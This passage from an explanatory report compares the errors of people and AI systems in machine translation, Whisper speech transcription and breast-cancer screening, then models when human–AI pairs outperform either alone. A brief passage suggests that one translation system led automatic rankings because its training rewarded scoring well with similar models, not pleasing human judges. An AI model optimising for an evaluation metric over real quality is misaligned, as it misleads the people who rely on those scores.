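The team's own entry allows a rough comparison between people and the best machines, because annotators rated it on many of the same passages as both. It trailed human translation from scratch by 5.7 points. Across the same six language pairs, it also trailed the average of six leading systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, by an average of 5.7 points, which would put people and the leading machines about level. Counting by document, it trailed the human translations by 11.3 points and the machines by about 9, which gives people a small lead. The passages used for the two comparisons are not identical,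 so a difference of a point or two means little.

The kind of text mattered more. The team's entry chose one of several models' translations for each document. On software text it was level with human translation from scratch, but on speech it was 14 points behind. The human translations scored almost the same on speech (83.4) as on everything else (83.8), while the entry scored 69.2 on speech and 80.2 on everything else. The models had translated automatic transcripts that contained errors, and the annotators judged the translations against the original video.

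Weaker models caused most of that fall. On spoken documents, the entry averaged 80.1 when it used GPT-5.5 or Gemini and 52.5 when it used a smaller open model. A strong model can often recover the meaning of a garbled transcript.

The entry's average also doesn't show how many of its passages were bad. Half scored 85 or more, but 15% scored below 50, and among speech passages 30% did. For someone who needs one particular document translated, the share of bad passages matters more than the average.

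### What linguists find when they take more time

WMT's annotators work fast, so they may overlook the errors that matter most. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, using English–Russian texts from the 2024 round. They hired 13 professional linguists to judge the human translation and the seven top-rated machine translations of 497 passages, 3,976 judgements in all. Under their method, RATE, a linguist gives each error a type and a severity from 1 to 5, then scores the translation separately for accuracy (whether it keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads naturally).

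The linguists spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each translated passage, compared with 34 seconds in the standard evaluation. They found 4.66 errors per passage, while the standard annotators found 0.65. The passages averaged about 35 words, so the linguists marked an error roughly every seven or eight words. Most of these translations had scored between 85 and 90 in the standard evaluation. Some of the errors were trivial, but 1.74 per passage were major.

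Another group used the ordinary ESA method with more time, about two and a half minutes per passage. These annotators were native Russian speakers with good English who were not required to have translation experience, and they found 3.34 errors. The form annotators fill in therefore seems to matter less than who they are and how long they spend on each passage.

Closer reading also changed the ranking. Under the 5-and-1 formula, the standard annotators gave the human translation 0.99 penalty points per passage, the best result of the eight. The linguists gave it 9.38, which put it behind two machines, Dubformer (8.21) and Claude 3.5 (9.27).

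| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency | Fluency minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 | +0.4 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 | −3.6 |
| Human | 80.8 | 87.1 | +6.3 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 | −3.3 |
| Unbabel Tower | 76.1 | 81.1 | +5.0 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 | +9.0 |
| Online-G | 71.5 | 77.3 | +5.8 |
| Llama 3 | 71.4 | 69.0 | −2.4 |

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best machines have overtaken people in accuracy but still trail in fluency. Two of the seven systems were more accurate than the human translation, and none was as fluent. Which translation is best overall depends on how much each quality counts. In a simple average, the human translation and Dubformer are within a tenth of a point of each other.

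Five of the six researchers work for Yandex, whose system came third for fluency and sixth for accuracy, so a method that gives fluency more weight suits their employer. That interest doesn't explain why the human translation came first for fluency. A bigger limitation is that the study covers only one language pair and one human translation. WMT25's human translation into Russian did far worse against machine translations, though its judges worked more quickly.

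The systems are also two years old. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes WMT24++, a test related to the one Popov and colleagues used, as mostly solved by the best current systems. Today's models would probably make fewer errors on these passages and may now be as fluent as the human translation, but linguists would have to do another slow reading to confirm this.

The study's breakdown by type pools the human and machine translations, so it describes the errors in good translations generally.

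| Type of error | Errors per passage | Average severity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unnatural or awkward wording | 1.96 | 2.80 |
| Mistranslation | 1.16 | 3.99 |
| Grammar and punctuation | 0.68 | 2.38 |
| Omission | 0.17 | 3.58 |
| Style | 0.15 | 2.22 |
| Too general, or left untranslated | 0.14 | 3.58 |
| Names | 0.13 | 3.31 |
| Too specific, or added information | 0.09 | 3.65 |
| Inconsistency | 0.07 | 4.50 |
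| Translated what should stay as it was | 0.02 | 4.38 |
| Other | 0.10 | 1.93 |

Errors of form, such as awkward wording and bad grammar, were about twice as common as errors of meaning but less severe, with an average severity of 2.74 compared with 3.89 for errors of meaning.

### Typical machine errors and typical human errors

An older study, *Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan, Yan and colleagues, 2024), is the most useful comparison of the kinds of errors people and machines make. GPT-4 and professional translators translated 1,600 sentences of news, technology and biomedicine between Chinese, English, Russian and Hindi. Junior translators typically had one or two years of experience, and senior translators at least ten. The translators were not allowed to use machine translation. Annotators marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each translation.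 GPT-4 made about as many errors as the junior translators and clearly more than the senior ones.

GPT-4 tended to translate too literally and to use different words for the same thing. It was also weak on grammar and names, but fatigue did not affect it. The human translators tended to read too much into the context, sometimes adding things that the source did not contain.

**Literal translations** are the machine errors people notice most easily. For example, "We've all been there" becomes a Russian sentence about having visited a place. A translator who knows the idiom won't make this mistake, but a junior one translating into or from a second language may.

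**Inconsistent terms** arise when a model translates the same term in different ways, particularly if it translates a long document in pieces. Popov and colleagues give the example of "squash" becoming a pumpkin in one sentence and a courgette in the next. This is a nuisance in a recipe, but a reader of a contract may conclude that two words refer to different things. This may be why the linguists rated inconsistency as the most severe type of error, though it occurred only about once in 14 passages.

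**Wrong gender** can occur when the target language marks gender and the source doesn't. The English "I was tired" doesn't reveal the speaker's gender, but the Russian verb has to. A translator can look for a name or a photograph, or ask the client, while a model given only the sentence has to guess. In special tests at WMT25, leading systems still struggled with gender in some language pairs, and with specialist terms and non-standard input.

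People worry most about lost negations and changed numbers, but the large evaluations don't count these errors separately. In RATE, a missing "not" would fall under mistranslation or omission, along with much milder errors. ESA doesn't record error types, so none of the 561,481 marks in the WMT26 data shows whether a negation, a dose or a date was wrong.

**Hallucination** in translation means fluent text with no basis in the source. MQM's error list includes it as a category. Yan and colleagues found that people also invent content, by over-interpreting. A human translator who writes that a minister stormed out of a meeting, when the source says only that the minister left, has probably inferred a mood from the rest of the story.

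**Writing in the wrong language** is an error that hardly any professional translator would make, because translators turn down jobs in languages they don't know. At WMT25, systems asked for Maasai often wrote Swahili, which belongs to a different language family, and systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write formal standard Arabic. The system Algharb, which came first in English–Chinese with 88.4, scored 3.2 in Egyptian Arabic.

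A system can translate well even when training data is scarce. Gemini scored 94.9 in Bhojpuri, another of the test's low-resource languages, and beat the human translation. But other systems scored as low as 1.7, so a user cannot use a system's record in Chinese or Ukrainian to predict how well it will translate a smaller language.

**Omissions and slips** are the classic human errors, because people skip lines, misread figures and tire towards the end of a long text. Models omit things too. The linguists found an omission in roughly one passage in six, but the pooled figures don't show whether people or models made more of them.

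In the WMT26 ratings, human translations from scratch had 1.22 marked errors per passage, 0.30 of them major, while the entry by Kanojia and colleagues had 1.58, 0.55 of them major. This is evidence against the idea that machines make fewer serious errors, but the entry was weaker than the best systems, and major errors can be errors of form as well as meaning. The evidence that machines distort meaning less than people do therefore comes mainly from the two leading systems in the RATE study.

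When millions of people use the same model, its typical errors affect many of them in the same way. For example, it may mistranslate a standard warning for everyone who pastes it in.

### Who can see the errors

People often call machine errors more dangerous than human ones because the text reads so well that someone who does not know the source language has no reason to doubt it. For example, "Take more than two tablets in the day" is nearly perfect English. Popov and colleagues similarly say that a reader has no way of noticing a missing phrase, but can see one that has been left in a foreign language.

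Their data allow a partial test of whether clumsy wording alerts readers to errors of meaning. The correlation (Kendall's tau) between the number of errors of meaning in a passage and its fluency score was −0.27, where −1 would mean that passages with more errors always read less well and 0 would mean no association. If we ignore ties, the passage with more errors of meaning in a randomly chosen pair reads less well about 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Fluency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, and the errors it fails to reveal are the more severe ones.

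This supports the claim that fluent errors are hard to see, but not the claim that the problem is peculiar to machines. The human translation was the most fluent of the eight but only third for accuracy. A reader who judged by style would have overrated it and underrated Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than it sounded. A point for fluency need not equal a point for accuracy, but on these figures only Yandex's system had a fluency score that exceeded its accuracy score by more than the human translation's did.

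Knowing both languages helps less than one might expect. The standard annotators could see the English source but caught only 21% of the errors that the linguists marked, while the slower ESA group caught 52%. A bilingual employee who skims a translation for half a minute is in much the same position as the standard annotators and will probably miss most of its errors.

Part of the shortfall is disagreement about what counts as an error. Almaghout and colleagues compared trained annotators who had marked the same translations under MQM. On a scale where 1 means complete agreement, their agreement was 0.51 for marking overlapping words, 0.45 when they also had to agree that the error was major, and 0.33 when they had to agree that it was minor. On whether a passage was free of errors, it was 0.10. Experts also disagree about whole translations. When Yan and colleagues asked six experts to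 choose between GPT-4's version and a professional's, most pairs agreed on only 50% to 70% of the 40 texts, where chance would give 50%.

Automatic checks also miss some errors. Kanojia and colleagues used scoring models to pick the best of several machine translations for each of 3,277 documents. Of the translations picked, 154 appeared to be in the wrong language, though nine of these were correct Indonesian that the language detector had misidentified as Malay. Of 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 came out in Russian. Any Kazakh reader would spot this at once, but the scoring models rated the fluent Russian above correct Kazakh. Adding a language check removed the problem.

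They also found that the scores were almost useless for predicting which of the better translations people would prefer. The scoring model they relied on most gave TranslateGemma the highest average, but human annotators gave its chosen translations 54 and Gemini's 81. Developers can make this mismatch worse by training on the scores. At WMT25, Shy-hunyuan-MT led the automatic ranking in all but one language pair but did considerably less well with human judges, perhaps because its training had rewarded it for scoring well with similar models.

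The general-purpose AI judge in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human translation from scratch an average rank of 13.3, well below corrected machine output at 1.3. Human annotators put translation from scratch first overall. One explanation the paper considers is that an AI judge scores translations higher when they stay close to the structure of the source, and marks down the freer choices that people make. If so, an AI checker would judge good human work most harshly and literal machine work most leniently.

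Machine translation differs from human translation in that people often use it when nobody present can read both languages. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated the Arabic caption on his photograph, "good morning", as "attack them" in Hebrew. No Arabic-speaking officer had read the post before the arrest. The police released him a few hours later.

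In a Kansas case, *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a highway patrol officer used Google Translate to ask a Spanish-speaking driver for permission to search his car. The Spanish question used a verb that means "look for", so its meaning was closer to "Can I find the car?" The judge excluded the drugs found in the search because the government had not shown that the driver understood what he was agreeing to.

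Both systems were much weaker than today's, and two cases can't establish how often such errors occur. But in both cases the output looked like an ordinary phrase, and the person acting on it could not check it against the original. An interpreter can also choose the wrong verb, but can hear a puzzled answer and ask the question again.

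## Speech recognition and breast-cancer screening

Human and AI errors are easier to compare in transcription and breast screening than in translation, because what a speaker said and whether a woman has cancer are matters of fact. In 2017, a speech recogniser and professional transcribers were equally accurate and made nearly the same kinds of error. But breast-screening software that is as accurate as a radiologist disagrees with the radiologist about nearly a quarter of cancers.

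### Transcribers and a recogniser of equal accuracy

The standard measure of a transcript is its word error rate, which counts the words it gets wrong, leaves out or adds:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

If someone says "She can see the doctor on Monday" and the transcript reads "She can't see a doctor Monday", the transcript has two substitutions and one deletion in seven spoken words, a word error rate of 43%. Writing "can't" for "can" counts the same as "a" for "the", although only the first reverses the meaning. Because added words also count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

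In *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, Stolcke and Droppo (2017) compared Microsoft's best recogniser with a commercial service in which one person transcribed each recording and another corrected it. On phone calls between strangers, the system's error rate was 5.8% and the transcribers' was 5.9%. On calls between friends and family, which are harder to follow, the rates were 11.0% and 11.3%.

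The system and the transcribers tended to make more errors on the same speakers. Across speakers, the correlation between their error rates was 0.65 for calls between strangers and 0.73 for calls between friends and family. The second figure rose to 0.80 when two people who had spoken only briefly on someone else's line were excluded. Both also made the most errors on the same short words, such as "a", "and", "it" and "is", although the transcribers left out more of them. In the calls between friends and family, the transcribers left out "I" 73 times and the system 44 times.

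The exception was the confusion of "uh" with "uh-huh". The system wrote "uh-huh" or a similar sound in place of "uh" or "um" 74 times, and the transcribers did so nine times. The words sound alike but have opposite meanings, since speakers say "uh" when they want to go on and "uh-huh" when they want the other person to continue. Stolcke and Droppo suggest that people notice the difference because they need it to take turns in conversation, whereas the system relied only on sounds and likely word sequences.

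Visitors to a speech-technology conference could barely tell human and machine errors apart. Shown the correct text next to both transcripts, they picked out the human one in 188 of 353 attempts (53%), which is not significantly better than guessing. Some of their correct answers relied on the "uh-huh" errors, which the researchers had told them about.

Both researchers worked for Microsoft, and their human benchmark was ordinary commercial transcription. A team at IBM used three transcribers in parallel, with a fourth checking their work, and got human error rates of 5.1% and 6.8% on the same recordings. The similarity of the errors is also less exact than the agreement a kappa score measures, because a person and a system can do equally badly on a speaker who mumbles and still miss different words.

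Recognisers have improved a great deal since then. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) puts the best error rates at around 2% for read speech and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech. Newer systems still tend to struggle with the same recordings as people, as de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) found in *Too Good to Be True*. They asked 20 people to transcribe short recordings, some clean, some noisy and some cleaned up by noise-reduction software. In noise, people had an error rate of about 14%, compared with 6% for a recent version of OpenAI's recogniser Whisper and 5% for its rival Parakeet. Yet across recordings, the correlation between people's accuracy and that of the newer recognisers was 0.81 to 0.87. Part of that correlation arises only because both people and recognisers do worse on degraded sound.

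The correlation also depends on how the researchers treated Whisper's worst failures. Whisper sometimes repeats words over and over, and in the worst case it made more than 21 errors for every word spoken. The researchers capped each recording's error rate at 100%. Without the cap, the correlation for one version of Whisper fell from 0.82 to 0.32. A system can therefore have much the same difficulties as people on most recordings but occasionally fail in a way no person would.

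### Sentences that nobody spoke

Whisper sometimes adds whole sentences that nobody said, the speech equivalent of hallucination in translation. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 recordings through it, each about a sentence long. The speakers were 437 Americans telling stories, describing pictures or talking about their lives. Some had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke and makes it hard to produce words.

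The researchers ran each recording through Whisper twice, between five days and about a month apart, because the text it invented tended to change between runs. They then hand-checked the transcripts that differed. They found invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%, which is probably an undercount because the method misses any invention that was the same both times.

In one recording, a speaker says someone had to call the fire department to rescue a father and a cat. Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. About 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes, 13% contained false names, relationships or illnesses, and 8% contained what they call false authority. The last group includes "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a Cinderella story,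 which many readers would find odd rather than harmful.

Whisper invented text for 1.7% of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2% of recordings of other speakers. Long pauses seem to be part of the reason. Speakers with aphasia were silent for an average of 41% of each recording, compared with 15% for the others. Whisper was more likely to invent text when a larger share of the recording was silent, though within each group, recordings with invented text had only one or two percentage points more silence than those without.

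Invented words are hard to detect from word error rate, because ten of them in a transcript of 1,000 words add only one percentage point. In a medical record, they can have serious consequences. *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites a news investigation which found that a tool built on Whisper had transcribed over 7 million doctor visits.

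When Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through Whisper again in December 2023, after an update, it invented text for only 12 of them. They found no comparable inventions by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller services on the same recordings, and concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. The comparison was unfair to Whisper because the recordings were chosen from those on which it had failed. However, Mei and colleagues used a broader sample and also found invented text only from Whisper, in at least 0.9% of its transcripts. People with aphasia accounted for about 70% of the recordings in that sample and 53 of the 56 confirmed cases. These transcripts date from October 2023, before the update, so they cannot show whether the update worked.

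Tests from 2026 show that the problem persists when there is no speech to transcribe. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) found that Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 62% of silent clips, 97% of music clips and 90% of clips of other sounds, where a person would write nothing. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 87% for the same model on sounds without speech, while *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of 40%. The rates vary with the sounds used and with what counts as output. If a lone full stop counts, every OpenAI version that Zolkepli tested wrote something for every clip.

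Other companies' recognisers do this too. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, tested three recent systems on noise and found that they wrote text for 25% to 29% of the files.

One part of Whisper encodes the sound, and another generates words that fit both the sound and the words so far, much as a translation model does. When the sound carries little information, the second part falls back on phrases that were common in its training, so Whisper invents text. Developers can put a separate speech detector in front of Whisper, so ordinary users probably meet the problem less often than these tests suggest. The problem is also rare in recordings already cut down to speech. Zolkepli searched for invented or endlessly repeated text and found it in 0.4% of clips from podcasts and videos cut in this way, but in 55% of uncut YouTube clips.

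Training a speech recogniser not to write words when nobody is speaking can make it miss real speech. One version of Whisper retrained with non-speech sounds wrote words for 17% of silent clips, but it recovered 41% of short spoken phrases, compared with 70% for the original. Zolkepli got better results by training on both non-speech sounds and computer-generated speech containing the phrases Whisper tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2% of silent clips and recovered 83% of the spoken phrases, but it still wrote words for about half of the real recordings without a voice.

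Speech recognition systems can also invent words in a subtler way, by tidying up what people said. *Enabling automatic transcription of child-centered audio recordings from real-world environments* (2025) describes a manual check of 200 utterances. In 84 of them, Whisper had changed words to make the speech more grammatical or complete, such as turning the fragment "what I'm thinking" into "that's what I'm thinking". These changes hardly matter in meeting notes, but they could mislead a speech therapist or anyone studying how children and parents talk.

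### The MASAI trial

Breast screening looks for a rare disease in women without symptoms. Suppose 1,000 women have a mammogram and seven of them have cancer. If the programme finds five of the seven, its sensitivity, the share of cancers it detects, is 71%. If it also calls back 15 of the other 993 women for tests that find no cancer, its specificity, the share of healthy women it correctly clears, is 98.5%.

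The two cancers it didn't find may be diagnosed later as interval cancers, which are cancers found after a normal screening result and before the next round. Not every interval cancer results from a reading error, because some tumours are invisible on the mammogram or grow afterwards. *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025) reviews 119 interval cancers from a Swiss programme. Radiologists who knew that cancer had followed saw no sign of it on 82 of the original mammograms.

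Many European programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists assess every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

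Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The figures for detection and workload come from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

| | Reading with AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
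| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | |

Radiologists with AI found 29% more cancers, and the false-positive rate was about 1.5% in both groups. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI did not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, and it narrowly succeeded. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the difference could easily be chance. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer larger than 2 cm (38 compared with 48), but the researchers report these counts only descriptively.

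Radiologists with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel considers a real benefit more likely, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Detection figures and sensitivity alone can't establish this benefit, because both rise when a programme finds more cancers, even if few would have become dangerous.

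MASAI measured radiologists who could see the software's marks, so it does not reveal which cancers the software would have missed alone.

### Which cancers each one misses

In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) ran AI software on mammograms from 249,402 Danish screenings, which included 2,033 cancers. Radiologists had already read the mammograms without the software. The researchers set the software's threshold so that its specificity matched that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram, at 97.7%. The table shows the share of cancers that the software and the first radiologists each flagged.

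| Cancers | Number | First radiologist | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,033 | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Found at screening | 1,475 | 84.9% | 78.4% |
| Interval | 558 | 7.0% | 21.0% |
| Up to 10 mm | 568 | 69.4% | 61.1% |
| 21 to 50 mm | 377 | 46.2% | 56.0% |
| Invasive lobular | 228 | 51.8% | 52.2% |

The AI and the first radiologist had almost the same overall sensitivity, but they disagreed on 23% of the cancers. The AI flagged three times as many interval cancers, but this comparison favours the AI because interval cancers are those the radiologists had let pass, so the first radiologist's score on them is bound to be low. The comparison on cancers found at screening favours the radiologist for a similar reason. Another radiologist reading the same mammograms independently would probably also have flagged more of the interval cancers than the first did, and fewer of those found at screening.

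The cancers counted as detected by the software also include some lucky guesses. *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, a Norwegian study, examined 120 interval cancers to which another product had given its highest score, and found that the product had marked the right place in 78% of them. If the same share held in Denmark, the AI would have correctly located about 91 of the 117 interval cancers it flagged, still more than twice the 39 that the first radiologist flagged.

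The AI and the radiologist disagreed on 23% of the cancers, which gives a kappa of about 0.5, so they shared many misses but far from all. Two radiologists also differ from each other. In Denmark, the first and second readers flagged 63.5% and 67.8% of the cancers, and the programme detected 74.0% after combining their readings. The two readers must therefore have disagreed on at least about 17% of the cancers, so their kappa was at most about 0.63. The AI's misses may be only slightly less similar to a radiologist's than a second radiologist's misses are.

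The Korean study *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* reports all four possible outcomes. The women had had cancer in one breast and later developed it in the other. Many also had ultrasound or other scans, which revealed cancers that the radiologists had missed on the mammogram.

| | AI flagged it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists found it on the mammogram | 205 | 38 |
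| Radiologists missed it on the mammogram | 66 | 145 |

The kappa here is 0.54, close to the Danish figure. The AI and the radiologists both missed 145 cancers, compared with about 85 expected if their errors were unrelated. The overlap is probably larger because some cancers barely show on a mammogram. Still, the AI flagged 66 of the 211 cancers that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 38 of the 183 that the AI missed. These women were not ordinary screening patients, so the exact shares may not apply to a screening programme.

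The larger studies find few consistent differences between the types of cancer that AI and radiologists detect. In Denmark, the AI and the first radiologist did equally well on lobular cancers, which tend to grow in thin lines instead of forming a lump. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a companion study, found no clear pattern across subgroups. *Comparing Prognostic Factors of Cancers Identified by Artificial Intelligence* (Oberije, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) examined 2,011 British cancers. Those flagged by AI and by the first reader were similar in size, grade and spread to the lymph nodes, but the first reader was better at finding non-invasive cancers. Several of the researchers worked for the software's maker, which would benefit if AI were found to fit easily into existing programmes.

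A smaller German study found sharper contrasts. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, had software read 15,356 women's mammograms alongside two radiologists, and doctors followed up suspicious findings from any of the three. The software alone flagged ten of the 115 cancers found. Nine of those ten were invasive, all of a slow-growing type. The software flagged 13 of 14 lobular cancers, while radiologists flagged seven on average.

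The software missed 13 cancers in the German study, including four of the 12 triple-negative ones, an aggressive type that lacks the three receptors many breast-cancer drugs target. An average radiologist would have missed two of the 12, a difference that could be due to chance. In one of the 13 cases, the software gave the mammogram its highest score because of a spot in the wrong breast. The software referred 1,223 women for discussion, compared with 887 for an average radiologist, so part of its higher sensitivity came from a lower threshold.

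Studies disagree about whether AI or radiologists are better at detecting small tumours. In the German study, the software flagged 92% of invasive tumours up to 10 mm and an average radiologist flagged 72%. In the Danish study, the radiologist did better on tumours of this size. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the cancers AI missed were smaller (median 9 mm) than those radiologists missed (median 21 mm). It used the same company's software as the Danish study, while the German study used a rival product, so the weakness may be specific to one product. In Denmark, the AI's advantage on larger tumours came entirely from interval cancers, which may have grown between the mammogram and the diagnosis.

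Some of the cancers that radiologists miss are easy to see afterwards. When van Winkel and colleagues showed 26 disputed cancers to 14 other radiologists, they chose "very visible" in 26% of their ratings of the human-missed cancers and 17% of their ratings of the AI-missed ones. With so few cancers, the difference could be due to chance, but it would fit the slips of attention that people also make when they label photographs.

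Breast density appears to affect the software less than it affects radiologists. Dense tissue can hide tumours because both look white on a mammogram. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, which covered 1,254 cancers, the software gave its highest score to every cancer that radiologists had found in the densest breasts. It also gave that score to 49% of the interval cancers in those breasts, compared with 40% of interval cancers in all breasts. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, all eight cancers that the AI missed were in the two least dense categories, as were 12 of the 15 missed by at least one human reader. But so were 84% of all the cancers in the study, so the AI result is weak evidence. In MASAI, AI support raised sensitivity by a similar amount whatever the density.

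An update can make screening software agree more often with radiologists without making it better at finding the cancers they miss. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, up from 87.1% with the older version. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share hardly changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%.

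### What makes errors coincide

People and machines tend to fail on the same cases when the recording or image lacks the information they need. A loud noise masks a word for both human listeners and speech recognition software, and neither a radiologist nor software can detect a tumour that leaves no trace on a mammogram. This probably explains much of the overlap between human and machine errors in noisy speech, and many of the 145 shared misses in Korea.

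People and AI systems make different errors when they use different information. Microsoft's recogniser could not draw on experience of conversation to tell "uh" from "uh-huh", as human transcribers could. The software in the Danish study had no access to a woman's earlier mammograms or medical history. But it applied the same procedure to every image, whereas radiologists have to stay alert through long runs of mammograms, fewer than one in 100 of which shows cancer.

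Training may also affect whether a system makes human-like errors. Speech recognisers learn mainly to reproduce text that people have written, while screening software can learn from biopsies, including those of cancers that radiologists initially missed. But Liu and colleagues' image classifiers learned from people's labels and still made different mistakes from people.

The overlap between human and machine errors depends on which inputs the test includes. Recognisers resemble people most when someone is speaking. Matching human accuracy on a test that contains only speech, even with similar errors, is therefore poor evidence of how a recogniser will behave when a patient pauses.

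## When a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes

If a person and a machine make different mistakes, each could correct some of the other's. In experiments, people with AI help usually do better than people alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. The person normally has the final say and often can't tell which of the machine's answers to trust.

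### The best a pair could do

In the earlier example of 1,000 images, the person makes 100 errors and the model makes 50. If someone could always pick the right answer when either of them had it, the pair would fail only on the images that both got wrong. That is 50 images (5%) if all the model's errors are also the person's, five (0.5%) if the errors are independent, and none if the errors never overlap.

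For other amounts of overlap, kappa gives the lowest possible error rate. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates, then

share that both get wrong = e₁e₂ + kappa × (1 − expected agreement) / 2

In the example, the lowest possible error rate is 0.005 + 0.07 × kappa. At a kappa of 0.4, which is within the range that recent vision models reach with people, this is 3.3%. That is better than the model's 5%, but well above the 0.5% that would be possible if the errors were independent.

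In practice, the right answers aren't known, so someone has to choose whenever the person and the model disagree. If their errors are independent, only one of them is right on 140 images: the model on 95 and the person on 45. Tossing a coin each time would produce 70 errors, plus the five that both make, for a total of 75, compared with 50 for the model alone. The table shows how often the choice has to be correct to match the model.

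| Overlap of errors | Lowest possible error rate | Images on which only one is right | Correct choices needed to match the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the model's errors are also the person's | 5% | 50 | 100% |
| Independent | 0.5% | 140 | 68% |
| No errors in common | 0% | 150 | 67% |

Something close to the first row can happen in medicine. *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two groups of physicians on 40 cases, counting a group as right on a case if most of its diagnoses were correct. The model was right on 36 cases, senior physicians on 23 and intermediate physicians on 16. Neither group was right on any case that the model got wrong. With the model's help, the senior physicians were right on 33 cases and the intermediate physicians on 27, still fewer than the 36 they would have reached by copying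 the model every time.

### How similar the partners have to be

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than either two people or two machines. This is a harder test than beating one partner alone, because adding a second person or a second machine also helps. They combined the answers with a statistical formula, so nobody had to decide which answer to believe.

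In their model, each observer gives every possible label a score. Let a_H and a_M be the average lead of the right label's score over the others, for people and machines, relative to the random noise in the scores. The correlation ρ measures how far two observers' scores rise and fall together. If the noise is the same for both, the most accurate pair is the one with the largest r:

person and machine: r² = (a_H² + a_M² − 2ρ_HM a_H a_M) / (1 − ρ_HM²)

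two people: r² = 2a_H² / (1 + ρ_HH)

two machines: r² = 2a_M² / (1 + ρ_MM)

When people and machines are equally accurate, a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than two people or two machines if their scores are less correlated than those of either other pair. When accuracy differs, the weaker partner may add too little for the mixed pair to do better. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate this with correlations of 0.33 for a person and a machine, 0.62 for two people and 0.71 for two machines. Under their formulas, the mixed pair then does best only if the machine's lead is between about 0.8 and 1.4 times the person's. If the person's and the machine's scores were uncorrelated, that range would widen to between about 0.5 and 2.4 times.

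A machine that is slightly worse than a person can therefore be a more useful partner than a second person, and a person can still help a machine that is slightly better. To test this, the researchers collected 28,997 classifications of distorted photographs from 145 people and compared them with those of five networks. Pairs of one person and one network generally did well, but pairing a person with AlexNet, an old and weak network, did not always beat pairing two people.

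Confidence ratings improved the results because they helped show which partner was more likely to be right on each image. On the most distorted photographs, the mixed pair was 63.6% accurate when the formula used only the two answers. Adding the person's confidence raised this to 68.6%, and adding the machine's instead raised it to 70.7%. Accuracy was 74.8% when the formula used both ratings and accounted for the labels that each partner tended to confuse.

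### Handing over uncertain cases

A deferral rule uses confidence to decide whether to use the model's answer or a person's. The simplest kind uses the model's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and a person's answer otherwise. Liu and colleagues used this kind of rule with their small photographs.

Suppose the model in the 1,000-image example passes the 150 images on which it is least confident to a person, and 30 of its 50 errors are among them. If the person gets 10% of those images wrong, the person makes 15 errors. The model's other 20 errors remain, so the total is 35 instead of 50. Even a perfect person could not reduce the total below 20, because the model was too confident about those 20 images to pass them on. If the model had been that confident about all 50 of the images it got wrong, the person would have corrected none of them and added 15 errors, for a total of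 65.

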